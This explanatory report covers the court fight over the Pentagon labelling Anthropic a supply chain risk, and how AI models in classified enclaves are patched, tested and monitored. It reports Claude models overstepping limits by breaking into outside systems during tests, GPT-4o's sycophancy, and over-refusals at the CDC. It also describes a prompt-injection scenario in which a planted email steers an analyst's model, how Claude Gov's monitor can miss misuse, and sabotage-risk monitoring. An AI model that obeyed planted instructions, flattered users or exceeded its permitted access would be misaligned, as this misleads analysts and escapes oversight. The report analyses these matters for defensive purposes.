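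That definition was so broad that the case did not depend on a kill switch. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The Pentagon has to take new versions eventually because, in the majority's words, it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It will therefore depend on a model shaped by a company that has refused to allow some lawful uses. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work that the department considered necessary and authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

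This argument is about version lag, because a static model protects the Pentagon from its developer only while the Pentagon is willing to keep using that model. Staff will eventually want a newer one, and the developer will have decided how it behaves.

Bot Mutiny reports that the court's account of the reasons behind Michael's memorandum included Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic cannot alter the guardrails or weights of the copy in the enclave, but it can change both in the next model it trains.

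The majority rejected Anthropic's other objections. It held that Hegseth did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude before making "a clean break". It found that the lack of advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic had received the supporting documents on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth had refused in June to change his mind. On free speech, it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

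Henderson based her dissent on the meaning of "manipulate". Because the act lists the word alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she argued that it should have a similar meaning, limited to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

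Her distinction between open and concealed limits, which the majority's definition does not make, fits the way agencies control updates. If a developer announces that its next model will refuse to help select targets without human approval, the Pentagon can test the refusal, plan around it or buy something else. It cannot do any of this with a concealed limit until the model fails in use.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court's ruling widened the conduct that could count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Responding to Lin's ruling, its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued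 in an institute statement that a company embedded in military systems can't expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

### Why both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. Those conclusions did not bind it, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review decisions under the 2018 act.

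| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply chain act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary who sabotages or subverts a system | Any person who manipulates a product so as to deny its function |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Main technical point | Anthropic cannot reach the installed version | Anthropic shapes the next version |
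| Result for the designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

The courts' technical findings are also compatible, since Lin was mainly describing the copy of Claude in the enclave and the majority in Washington was mainly describing the copy that would replace it. Lin also discussed future versions, but she asked whether they created an emergency and whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage one. The majority asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably worry about depending on them. A cautious official could answer no to both of Lin's questions and yes to the majority's.

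The different statutes don't fully explain why the two courts differed. They also drew conflicting conclusions about the secretary's motive from much the same events. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the company's advocacy and its exclusion. The designations were legally separate, but the same secretary signed them on the same day after the same argument.

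### Whether testing answers the worry about the next version

The Pentagon tests every new Claude model and can refuse to use it. How well this addresses the D.C. Circuit's concern depends on what kind of change the department fears.

Open refusals are the easiest to catch. Suppose Anthropic trained its next model to turn down one targeting request in 20. Evaluators who tried 60 such requests would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal:

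1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If testing revealed an unwanted restriction in a new model, the Pentagon could reject it and keep the old one without harming any operation. But testing gives the Pentagon no way to obtain a better model. If Anthropic's next three models all had the same restriction, the Pentagon would be stuck with an ageing version for as long as it stayed with Anthropic. The majority was right that a static model does not solve this problem.

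The Pentagon might be able to replace Claude with another supplier's model. By May it had agreements with eight companies, and it gave its offices about six months to stop using Claude. If another company's model is good enough, the most the Pentagon should lose by rejecting a restricted version of Claude is the time it takes to switch. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules do not deal with Claude inside products that other contractors supply. Lin pointed to existing rules on subcontractors and found no explanation of why they were inadequate. On this evidence, the "amber" argument is a good reason to have a second supplier ready but a much weaker reason to label the first a security risk.

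Unintended restrictions are probably more common. General safety training might make a new Claude slightly more reluctant to discuss weapons, so that it reports the contradictions in the analyst's field reports except those about explosives. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 were of this kind. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. Tests on realistic prompts should reveal most such changes, and the evaluators can then ask the developer to correct them. Since motive is irrelevant under the majority's definition, even an accidental change might count as a supply chain risk if it blocked an important function.

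Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to test for, because no set of tests can rule out a response that appears only in conditions the testers did not try. That is true of every developer's models, so it can't justify excluding only Anthropic without some reason to think Anthropic is more likely to hide something. The government's evidence was an open contract dispute, some hostile publicity and one executive's question about a military operation. The evidence against it included two years of work under the same restrictions, a Top Secret clearance and consistently good feedback. A company planning to sabotage its own model would also have done better to sign the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet.

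The government's lawyers weakened their own position by telling Lin that the risk of secret changes existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She concluded from this that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the disputed term. By the same logic, OpenAI's acceptance of "all lawful purposes" gives the Pentagon no protection against hidden behaviour in an OpenAI model.

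OpenAI may fit the majority's definition more closely than Anthropic did. If one of the classifiers that OpenAI says it controls blocked a lawful request, the company would have denied a function of a running system, something Anthropic could never do. OpenAI is safer mainly because it accepted the Pentagon's contract language. Henderson's warning about replacement suppliers therefore seems well founded. In any later disagreement over a classifier, both sides would know that the Pentagon could threaten a designation.

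### Where the cases stand

Lin's order set aside the Section 3252 designation and barred agencies from enforcing the directives against Anthropic. She also denied the government's request to pause the order for seven days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. A week later, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 act remained in force because Lin's ruling did not cover it.

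The D.C. Circuit's decision left that designation in place, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, meaning by the full court instead of a three-judge panel. Appeals courts grant few of these requests, but Anthropic could still go to the Supreme Court if this one fails. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

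In California, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. That court put the appeal on hold until the Washington case was over, and the appeal was still pending in October. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about the government's motive, the two appeals courts will have interpreted the same events differently, which would give the Supreme Court more reason to take the dispute.

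Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether the government can force a developer to supply a model without restrictions or to train a new one that behaves as the Pentagon wants.

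## How safety and security fixes get in

Both courts were considering changes to Claude that the Pentagon feared. The developer and the Pentagon both want safety and security fixes, but these still have to get past the security boundary, the evaluators and the authorizing official. How quickly a fix gets in depends mainly on which layer of the system has the fault.

### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | Usual fix | Can the fix enter without new weights? |
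|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unreliable behaviour in the weights | The model invents a contradiction between two field reports | Retrain the model and replace it | No, though a new system prompt may reduce the harm |
| A new way around the safeguards | A phrase gets the model to answer questions it normally refuses | Change a classifier or the system prompt | Yes, if the enclave has a classifier that can block |
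| Excessive refusals | The model won't summarize a report on explosives | Change the settings, or train a variant for the work | Only if a classifier or the prompt causes the refusal |
| A flaw in the serving software | An attacker can crash the server or take it over | Ordinary software patch | Yes |

A change to the system prompt is a few lines of text that the integrator can type in on the high side without transferring a file. A classifier must be transferred, but it is usually much smaller than the main model, and evaluators can concentrate on what it blocks and allows. A patch to the serving software doesn't change the weights, so evaluators mainly need to check that the system still runs and that the answers haven't changed.

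There are fewer ways to fix Claude Gov quickly than the commercial version of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts but cannot block them, so a better monitor of the same kind would score prompts more accurately but still not block them. If someone discovers a phrase that gets past Claude Gov's training, the agency can change the system prompt, wait for a new model or restrict who uses the system. OpenAI's deployment should be quicker to repair if the company can update its classifiers, as it says it can.

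Developers can also change a model's behaviour without replacing all of its weights. They train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the serving software applies on top of the original model. An adapter may be a hundredth of the model's size and would be easy to transfer, but it can affect any answer, so evaluators would have to test it much as they test a new model. Whether any developer repairs classified models this way is not public. Anthropic gave evidence in court that its updates replace the whole model.

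Engineers have to find out which layer a fault is in before they can fix it. If the model refuses to summarize a report on explosives, the cause could be its training, a classifier, or a line in the system prompt that the integrator wrote for another purpose. An engineer can run the same request with the classifier off, then with a blank system prompt, and see when the refusal disappears. The developer can do this in minutes on a commercial service, but in an enclave the operator has to run the tests or write an unclassified version of the request for the developer to try at its own offices.

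Sometimes an agency has the wrong variant of a model, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did with the commercial Claude in 2025. If a more suitable variant already has approval on the same network, switching to it should be much faster than waiting for new training.

### How OpenAI withdrew a faulty update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. The date comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

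| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The GPT‑4o sycophancy episode lasted about five days. The new system prompt reduced the harm within hours, and restoring the old weights removed the faulty version a day or so later. OpenAI still had the previous version, so it didn't need to train anything. It also had plenty of feedback, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

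The update had done well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway, which it later described as the wrong decision. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had caused the problem together. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

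Suppose the same update had reached a classified network. The analyst with forty field reports tells the model she suspects one source of lying, and it agrees, finding contradictions to support her. She may well be pleased with the answer. If a colleague notices the problem, someone has to describe it to OpenAI without revealing anything classified. OpenAI could then send new wording for the system prompt over an unclassified line, and the integrator could enter it that day if the agency agreed.

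Replacing the weights would take longer. If the operator had kept the previous version installed and approved, it might be able to switch back quickly. Otherwise the agency would need another delivery, which would have to be tested and approved, and the analyst would use the faulty model with a better prompt for weeks.

But version lag would probably have prevented the problem. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after its release, so an agency that took even two weeks to install new versions would have heard about the fault first. The Pentagon's 30-day target would also have left plenty of time. However, lag protects only against faults that the public encounters. Commercial users can't find an error in the way Claude Gov handles intelligence reports, because they have neither the model nor the reports.

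An agency would also need to know which version of a model it had. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year without changing its name, so a warning about "GPT-4o" would not have identified the affected version.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between someone noticing a fault and the fix going into use. It is the sum of five steps:

exposure window = report + fix + transfer + test + approve

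"Report" is the time it takes for a usable description to reach whoever can make the fix. The figures below are illustrative, because no agency has published its own. Suppose reporting takes 2 days, the fix 3, transfer 2, testing 21 and approval 14:

2 + 3 + 2 + 21 + 14 = 42 days

On a commercial service, the last three steps are immediate, so the window is 2 + 3 = 5 days. This is a simplification, since a commercial developer also has to test its fixes, but it can test them while making them and needs nobody else's approval.

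| Improvement | New window | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer takes no time | 40 days | 2 |
| The developer makes the fix in 1 day | 40 days | 2 |
| Approval takes 1 day | 29 days | 13 |
| Testing takes 7 days | 28 days | 14 |
| Testing takes 7 days and approval takes 1 | 15 days | 27 |

In this example, a faster data link would make almost no difference. Testing takes the longest, but it can reveal that a fix doesn't work, so it is better to first shorten approval, where the file is just waiting for a signature. An official who follows the tests as they happen could decide the day after they finish. The right amount of testing also depends on the fix. Automated checks may be enough for a small patch to the serving software, but not for a new model.

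A fix that fails its tests makes the window much longer. Breaking Defense's *Why patching networks against cyberattacks is ‘very scary’* (2026) describes a case at the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose scanner had found a previously unknown flaw in a company's software. The company took several weeks to issue a patch, a second scan showed that it didn't work, and the agency had to request another. In the example above, a failure on the last day of testing would come after 28 days, and a second fix, transfer, test and approval would add 40, for a total of 68. Testing the fix on an unclassified copy of the system before the transfer could catch some failures much earlier.

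The window measures time, but the harm also depends on how often the fault occurs. Suppose users ask the model 5,000 questions a day and the fault spoils one answer in 1,000, or five a day. Over 42 days it spoils 210 answers, and over five days it spoils 25. Now suppose that after two days the integrator changes the system prompt and removes four fifths of the errors:

2 days × 5 + 40 days × 1 = 50 spoiled answers

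Cutting testing from 21 days to seven without changing the prompt would still leave 28 × 5 = 140. A partial fix that staff can make inside the enclave can therefore prevent more harm than getting the complete fix two weeks sooner. The agency should still try the new prompt on a set of saved questions first, since a prompt that discourages flattery could also make the model dispute correct statements.

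### How fast agencies patch ordinary software

There are no public figures for how long agencies take to fix frontier models in enclaves. The closest evidence is about ordinary software, including software that serves models.

In August 2025 the security company Wiz described a chain of serious flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's widely used program for serving AI models. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory. An attacker could use that name to read and write there, and eventually take control of the server without a password. The attacker could then steal the weights or alter the model's answers. Wiz had reported the flaws in May and NVIDIA released the fix in August, so the "fix" step took over two months. In November 2025 another security company, Oligo, found that several serving programs, including vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, read incoming data in the same unsafe way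 because developers had copied code between projects. It is not publicly known whether any classified deployment uses these programs.

Civilian agencies have strict deadlines for fixing the worst flaws. *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in June 2026, bases urgency on four factors: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw rates worst on all four, agencies must fix it within three days and check whether anyone has already used it against them. They must follow this timetable from 7 December. The law firm Wiley, in its alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and noted that three days is possible only if a patch or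 workaround already exists.

At one large agency, CISA found that only 1% of flaws fell within the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop. Even among flaws that attackers were known to be using, organizations completely fixed only 26% in 2025, with a median time of 43 days, according to a Verizon report cited by CyberScoop. A 42-day window would therefore not be unusual even without an air gap.

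CISA's order does not apply to national security systems, or to certain other systems that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies run. The Pentagon's own manual requires its offices to fix vulnerabilities and track the work in a plan, according to the department inspector general's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities* (DoW OIG, 2026).

The civilian deadlines may affect classified clouds indirectly. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, is making similar rules mandatory from 7 December, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Some of the companies covered by these rules also run classified regions that closely resemble their commercial ones, so they may have patches ready for the enclave sooner. But releasing a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Google reported in November that attackers were using language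 models to do this, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Releasing a commercial patch sooner can therefore make each day of delay in the enclave more dangerous.

The Pentagon's record on patching is poor. In June 2026 its inspector general, DoW OIG (2026), summarized 12 reports from the previous seven years, including audits of classified mobile devices and of access points to SIPRNet, the Secret network. Offices had repeatedly failed to scan their networks consistently, fix what they found or install updates on time. Backlogs grew because staff missed tests, officials deferred approvals and sites installed patches unevenly. The inspector general gives no typical patching time for classified networks, but warns that attackers can now target a newly known weakness within hours. The department had nonetheless completed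 35 of the 41 recommendations.

A shortage of skilled staff can delay repairs for years. In the Air Force audit, published in May 2026, the inspector general found that officials had still not acted on some flaws that assessors identified between 2019 and 2021. All five bases the auditors visited lacked people with the expertise to fix them. The flaws were in control systems for services such as power and water, so the audit is weak evidence about a classified cloud region with the provider's own engineers on site. It is more relevant to a standalone server room that an agency has to maintain by itself.

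Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs the Defense Information Systems Agency and the Pentagon's cyber defence command, admitted in September that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, and said staff could no longer defer patches (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). He said attackers can use AI to combine several flaws that each seem insignificant. An agency that fixes only the flaws with the highest severity scores could therefore still leave attackers all the flaws they need.

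### The NSA outage and the risk of haste

On 21 October 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI warned of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and told organizations to update immediately or take their systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). Six days later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies until that Thursday to address the flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

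On 17 November the NSA's classified network, NSANet, began to fail. The agency closed its headquarters campus to most employees that evening. The next day it staggered their arrival because logging in put the most strain on the network, according to *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). The disruption lasted three days.

The NSA said the trouble arose during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some NSA systems to "not come back up" as expected. The two accounts are compatible, and a source familiar with the outage told Matishak that Clayton was right. The agency said its most important capabilities kept working. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) also cites two sources who said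 intelligence operations had not suffered at the agency's Georgia facility, where the workplace was also disrupted.

None of these accounts mentions an AI model, but a model's serving software also has to restart after many patches. If the restart fails, analysts lose access to the model.

The dates are also rare evidence of how long patching takes on a classified network. If Clayton's explanation is correct, the NSA was still dealing with PHP 27 days after telling others to update immediately. It may have patched its most exposed systems in October and the internal network later, which would have been sensible.

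In August, officials responsible for these networks had already described the conflict between patching systems and keeping them running. Roger Greenwell, chief information officer at the Defense Information Systems Agency, told a conference that companies were issuing patches at an unprecedented rate but that "we can't afford the downtime", according to Breaking Defense. His counterpart at the State Department, Colin Hankey, said there was no longer time to work out exactly what each patch would do. When Russia's war in Ukraine began, officials at US Strategic Command, which oversees nuclear forces, first thought of stopping all patching. They found this untenable and set up a team to review every planned interruption.

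Strategic Command's solution is better than a general rule to hurry or wait. An enclave with several copies of a model can go further by patching one server first, sending it a small share of the questions, and patching the rest only if the patch works. A bad patch then reduces capacity without stopping the service. This requires spare chips, so an agency that has none may have to choose between a planned interruption and leaving the flaw unpatched.

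### What isolation protects against

An enclave needs some patches less urgently than a public website does. Someone on the internet can't send requests to a server on SIPRNet, so flaws like those in Triton are much harder to exploit there. Public exposure is also one of the four factors in CISA's criteria, so a server in an enclave would not qualify for the three-day limit even if the order covered it. Six weeks of careful testing may be reasonable for a flaw that an attacker can use only over a network connection.

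Isolation also limits what an attacker gains. An attacker who took over a server behind a one-way link could not easily send out documents or weights, but could still delete data or alter the model's answers.

Attacks can still cross the barrier. The inspector general's summary warns that attackers could use weaknesses in less sensitive systems to move into national security systems. Malicious software can also arrive on a removable drive, which is probably how Stuxnet reached the isolated computers that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges.

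An air gap does not stop insiders, who already have access to the network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with authorized access to SIPRNet, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from it. An insider could use a flaw in the serving software to read other people's questions, or a known trick to get past the model's safeguards. Maven alone has more than 50,000 users, so it would be unwise to assume that all of them are trustworthy.

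Poisoned documents can get in through normal work, because intelligence agencies collect material written by their opponents. Suppose one of the analyst's forty field reports quotes an intercepted email containing an instruction for any AI model to treat a certain source as reliable. Models sometimes follow such text as if it came from the user, a problem called prompt injection. A filter at the boundary would probably let the report through, since it is a valid file containing ordinary words. The person who wrote the email needs no connection to the enclave and won't find out whether the trick worked, but they can practise on a public version of the model.

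A model can make errors without an attacker. The district court recorded that Claude can give answers that reflect mistaken judgments in its training data, and that the risk is greater when it acts with little human supervision. An air gap doesn't reduce these errors, and it makes them slower to fix.

Agencies should rank flaws by how they could cause harm inside the enclave. The fix for a server flaw that only an outsider could exploit can usually wait for full testing. A flaw that an ordinary user or a document can trigger is as urgent as on a commercial service, and may justify disabling a tool or changing the system prompt until a complete fix arrives.

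## What developers lose when they cannot see failures

An agency can rank only the flaws it knows about. On a commercial service, the developer finds many flaws through telemetry, which is the logs, usage data and error reports that the system sends it. Claude Gov sends nothing to Anthropic, so the company depends on what the government chooses to pass on.

### What developers learn from a running model

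| What the developer learns about | Typical sign in the logs | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | One account asks for the same forbidden thing in many different ways | Close the account and use the attempts to train a classifier |
| New attacks | Unrelated accounts start using the same odd phrase | Retrain the classifier now, and train the next model to resist the phrase |
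| Refusal rates | Refusals on one subject jump after a release | Correct the settings and add legitimate questions to the next model's training |
| Errors in long tasks | Agents repeat a step, or users give up at the same point | Turn the failed tasks into practice problems for the next version |
| Differences between tests and real use | Users complain about something no test measured | Write a new test and run it on every later version |

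Rare faults show up only in large numbers of conversations. Suppose a fault spoils one answer in 100,000. A service that gives 100 million answers a day produces 1,000 bad ones daily, enough for engineers to work out what they have in common. An enclave that handles 5,000 questions a day produces one bad answer every 20 days. An analyst there who asks 20 questions each working day would meet the fault about once in 20 years, and would have no reason to think it was part of a pattern.

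Long tasks need more detailed logs. If an agent works through 50 steps and produces a bad answer, the mistake may have come at step 4, and developers can't tell that from the answer alone.

Even on commercial services, developers don't see everything, because some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no prompts. But when a developer does keep logs, it can search them later for problems it didn't know about at the time. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during three security tests. A contractor had set up the tests as closed simulations but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it discovered that the search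 had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

The transcripts also helped to explain the failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a critic of the company pointed to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later walked back. A month after the disclosure, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its security practices and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. It had already made some changes by then. Someone who knew only that the test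 was connected to the internet would probably have fixed only the connection.

These were Anthropic's own test and training logs, not customers' conversations, and the company had held some of them for months without noticing the problem. Keeping logs therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will read them in time, but on a classified network Anthropic can't go back and read them at all.

### Claude Gov's monitor

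The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores and cannot intervene, and that Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. The government or one of its contractors presumably holds the scores, but there is no public evidence that anyone reviews them.

A monitor that scores prompts is designed to find misuse by people and will miss most mistakes by the model. When the analyst asks where her forty field reports contradict each other, the monitor should give her harmless question a low score, even if the model then invents a contradiction.

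The monitor may not be very good at finding misuse either. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is misuse, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of all other prompts. In an enclave with 5,000 prompts a day, it would flag about 50 harmless prompts a day and one real case about every two days. Military work involves many questions about explosives and targets, which a monitor developed on public conversations could easily mistake for misuse. If that raised the share of harmless prompts it flags to 10%, reviewers would have to read more than 1,000 flagged prompts to find each real case. On a commercial service, the developer would look at the false alarms and retrain the monitor. Anthropic can't see the false alarms from Claude Gov, so it can improve the monitor only if someone in the enclave describes them.

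### The CDC refusals, and the same fault in an enclave

Claude's refusals at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 show what a developer can do about a fault it knows of. The CDC was using the commercial Claude, which was trained for the general public. Such a model may treat the questions a public health agency has to ask about dangerous diseases as attempts to make a weapon, though the court order doesn't specify what the refused prompts were about.

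Anthropic and its partners worked on the problem once the company knew of it. The district court did not record how Anthropic found out, so the company could have learned of it from a complaint instead of telemetry. The fix may also have taken a while. In one of the emails Amodei and Michael exchanged between December 2025 and March 2026, the issue was described as "now almost resolved".

If this had happened on a classified network, Anthropic would probably still have heard about it eventually, because refusals are the easiest failures to report. The user notices every one and can often write an unclassified prompt that gets the same refusal, which Anthropic's engineers could study at their own offices. But Anthropic could not have counted the refusals, seen which other questions the model was refusing, or checked whether the fix worked. Some users would have gone back to doing the work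 by hand without telling anyone.

Wrong answers are much less likely to come to the developer's attention. Suppose a model gives 210 wrong answers in six weeks. Users notice a third of them and report a tenth of those they notice, and security staff clear half of the reports for release:

210 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 3.5

The developer hears about three or four. If the model had refused 210 legitimate questions instead, users would have noticed all of them, and the developer would have heard about ten or eleven. These inputs are illustrative, but the difference is probably real, and it could affect the next version. A developer that hears mainly about refusals will tend to train its model to refuse less, and may not learn that the model also needs to be more accurate. Anthropic listed fewer refusals of classified material first among the improvements in Claude Gov. Customers very likely needed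 this, but there is no public information on whether they also sent back many examples of wrong answers.

Anthropic gave evidence in the lawsuit that, outside the contract dispute, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. This helped rebut the charge that the company was a threat, but it is weak evidence that Claude rarely failed. Agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and at least one, the CDC, had found a fault in it.

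Both sides now have reasons to be less open. In their briefs, government lawyers repeatedly cited the CDC refusals as a reason for losing trust in Anthropic, even though the company had helped fix them. They also cited the executive's question about Claude's use in a military operation. Another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to ask how its model is performing.

### Safety commitments on classified networks

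AI developers publish several kinds of safety documents. A safety framework sets out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous, a system card describes how a particular model was tested, and a risk report estimates how likely the company's models are to cause serious harm. Anthropic's documents are the most useful here because more is public about the classified use of Claude than of any other model.

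Anthropic's risk reports neither clearly exempt classified deployments nor assess them separately. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rates the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the assessment as covering internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The Pentagon's use of Claude is external, but Anthropic has not said which public models, if any, the Claude Gov models are based on, so it is unclear whether the assessment applied to them.

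By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributed to the recent security incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated" for most threats from internal use. For external use, it describes such harm as less likely in the first place but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The appendix on monitoring covers internal use, where Anthropic can scan its logs, block some actions and review the code its models write, none of which it can do in an enclave.

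Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. The last is a model undermining decisions within major governments, and a model that helps write classified intelligence assessments would be well placed to do that.

Part of Anthropic's argument is that a model would have to reason about a harmful plan many times before it succeeded, and that monitoring would catch it at least once. Suppose the model has to think about its plan during 30 separate tasks, and the monitoring catches one such task in ten. The chance of catching it at least once is:

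1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

A developer that sees none of the tasks has no chance of noticing a failure. The government could do this monitoring itself, but Claude Gov's monitor would be poorly suited to it, because it scores what users ask and the warning signs would be in the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz doubted the argument even for Anthropic's own systems, because the company did not notice the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

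Other commitments apply to Claude Gov only in part. Anthropic published no safety test results when it announced the models, and testing before delivery cannot replace monitoring afterwards. The company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, covered only its mainline, general-access models when Anthropic published it in January 2026. This matters for the risk report because Anthropic's definition of misalignment includes behaviour that is inconsistent with "the model's constitution". It is not publicly known which document, if any, guides Claude Gov's behaviour.

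Anthropic's safety framework has also become more flexible. According to Mowshowitz, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized the company for abandoning its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it could not give enough assurance of its models' safety. Amodei defended the change as necessary. Even the older commitments would have been hard to apply to an enclave, since Anthropic might never see evidence of a problem there and could not withdraw the model if it did.

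### METR's review of the August risk report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

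METR's review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Since Jurkovic and colleagues were so critical, Anthropic's veto power probably did little to soften the result. The lack of other evidence is a bigger limitation, because METR could not check for itself how well the monitoring worked.

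METR's main reason for reassurance applies to classified networks better than Anthropic's monitoring does. A model that can't carry out a long, hidden campaign on Anthropic's computers probably can't do so on SIPRNet either. Version lag helps, because the enclave usually has an older, less capable model. But this protection weakens with every new version, and if the Pentagon meets its 30-day target, more capable models will arrive sooner without Anthropic having any better view of what they do there.

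The conclusion is also narrow because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's threat model excludes honest mistakes. An agency could accept that the risk of catastrophe is low and still have a model that regularly confuses two people with similar names. Analysts are much more likely to face such errors than a catastrophe, and neither the risk report nor METR's review offers any assurance about them.

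### Why the government keeps the logs

The Pentagon has not published a full explanation of why it withholds logs, but most of the likely reasons follow from ordinary secrecy rules. Prompts can contain classified information, such as field reports that could identify their sources. Only people with a security clearance and a work-related need to know may read that information, and most of a developer's engineers have neither. A company that collected prompts from many agencies would also become an obvious target for foreign spies.

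Data without any text can also be revealing. If questions about a particular port rise tenfold in a week, someone who saw only the count could guess that an operation was coming.

The Pentagon also doesn't want suppliers judging its operations. Michael objected when an Anthropic executive asked about Claude's use in a single operation. The company hadn't seen any prompts when it asked, and it could have asked many more questions if it had full logs.

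This is a strong case for withholding prompts and answers, but a much weaker one for withholding summary figures, such as the share of prompts a model refused across a whole network during a quarter. If the government released that number three months late, a foreign intelligence service would learn very little, while the developer would know whether refusals were rising. The Pentagon could also publish how often the monitor gives high scores, although the scores would be hard to interpret without the prompts. Neither figure would give the developer any say over how the military uses the model.
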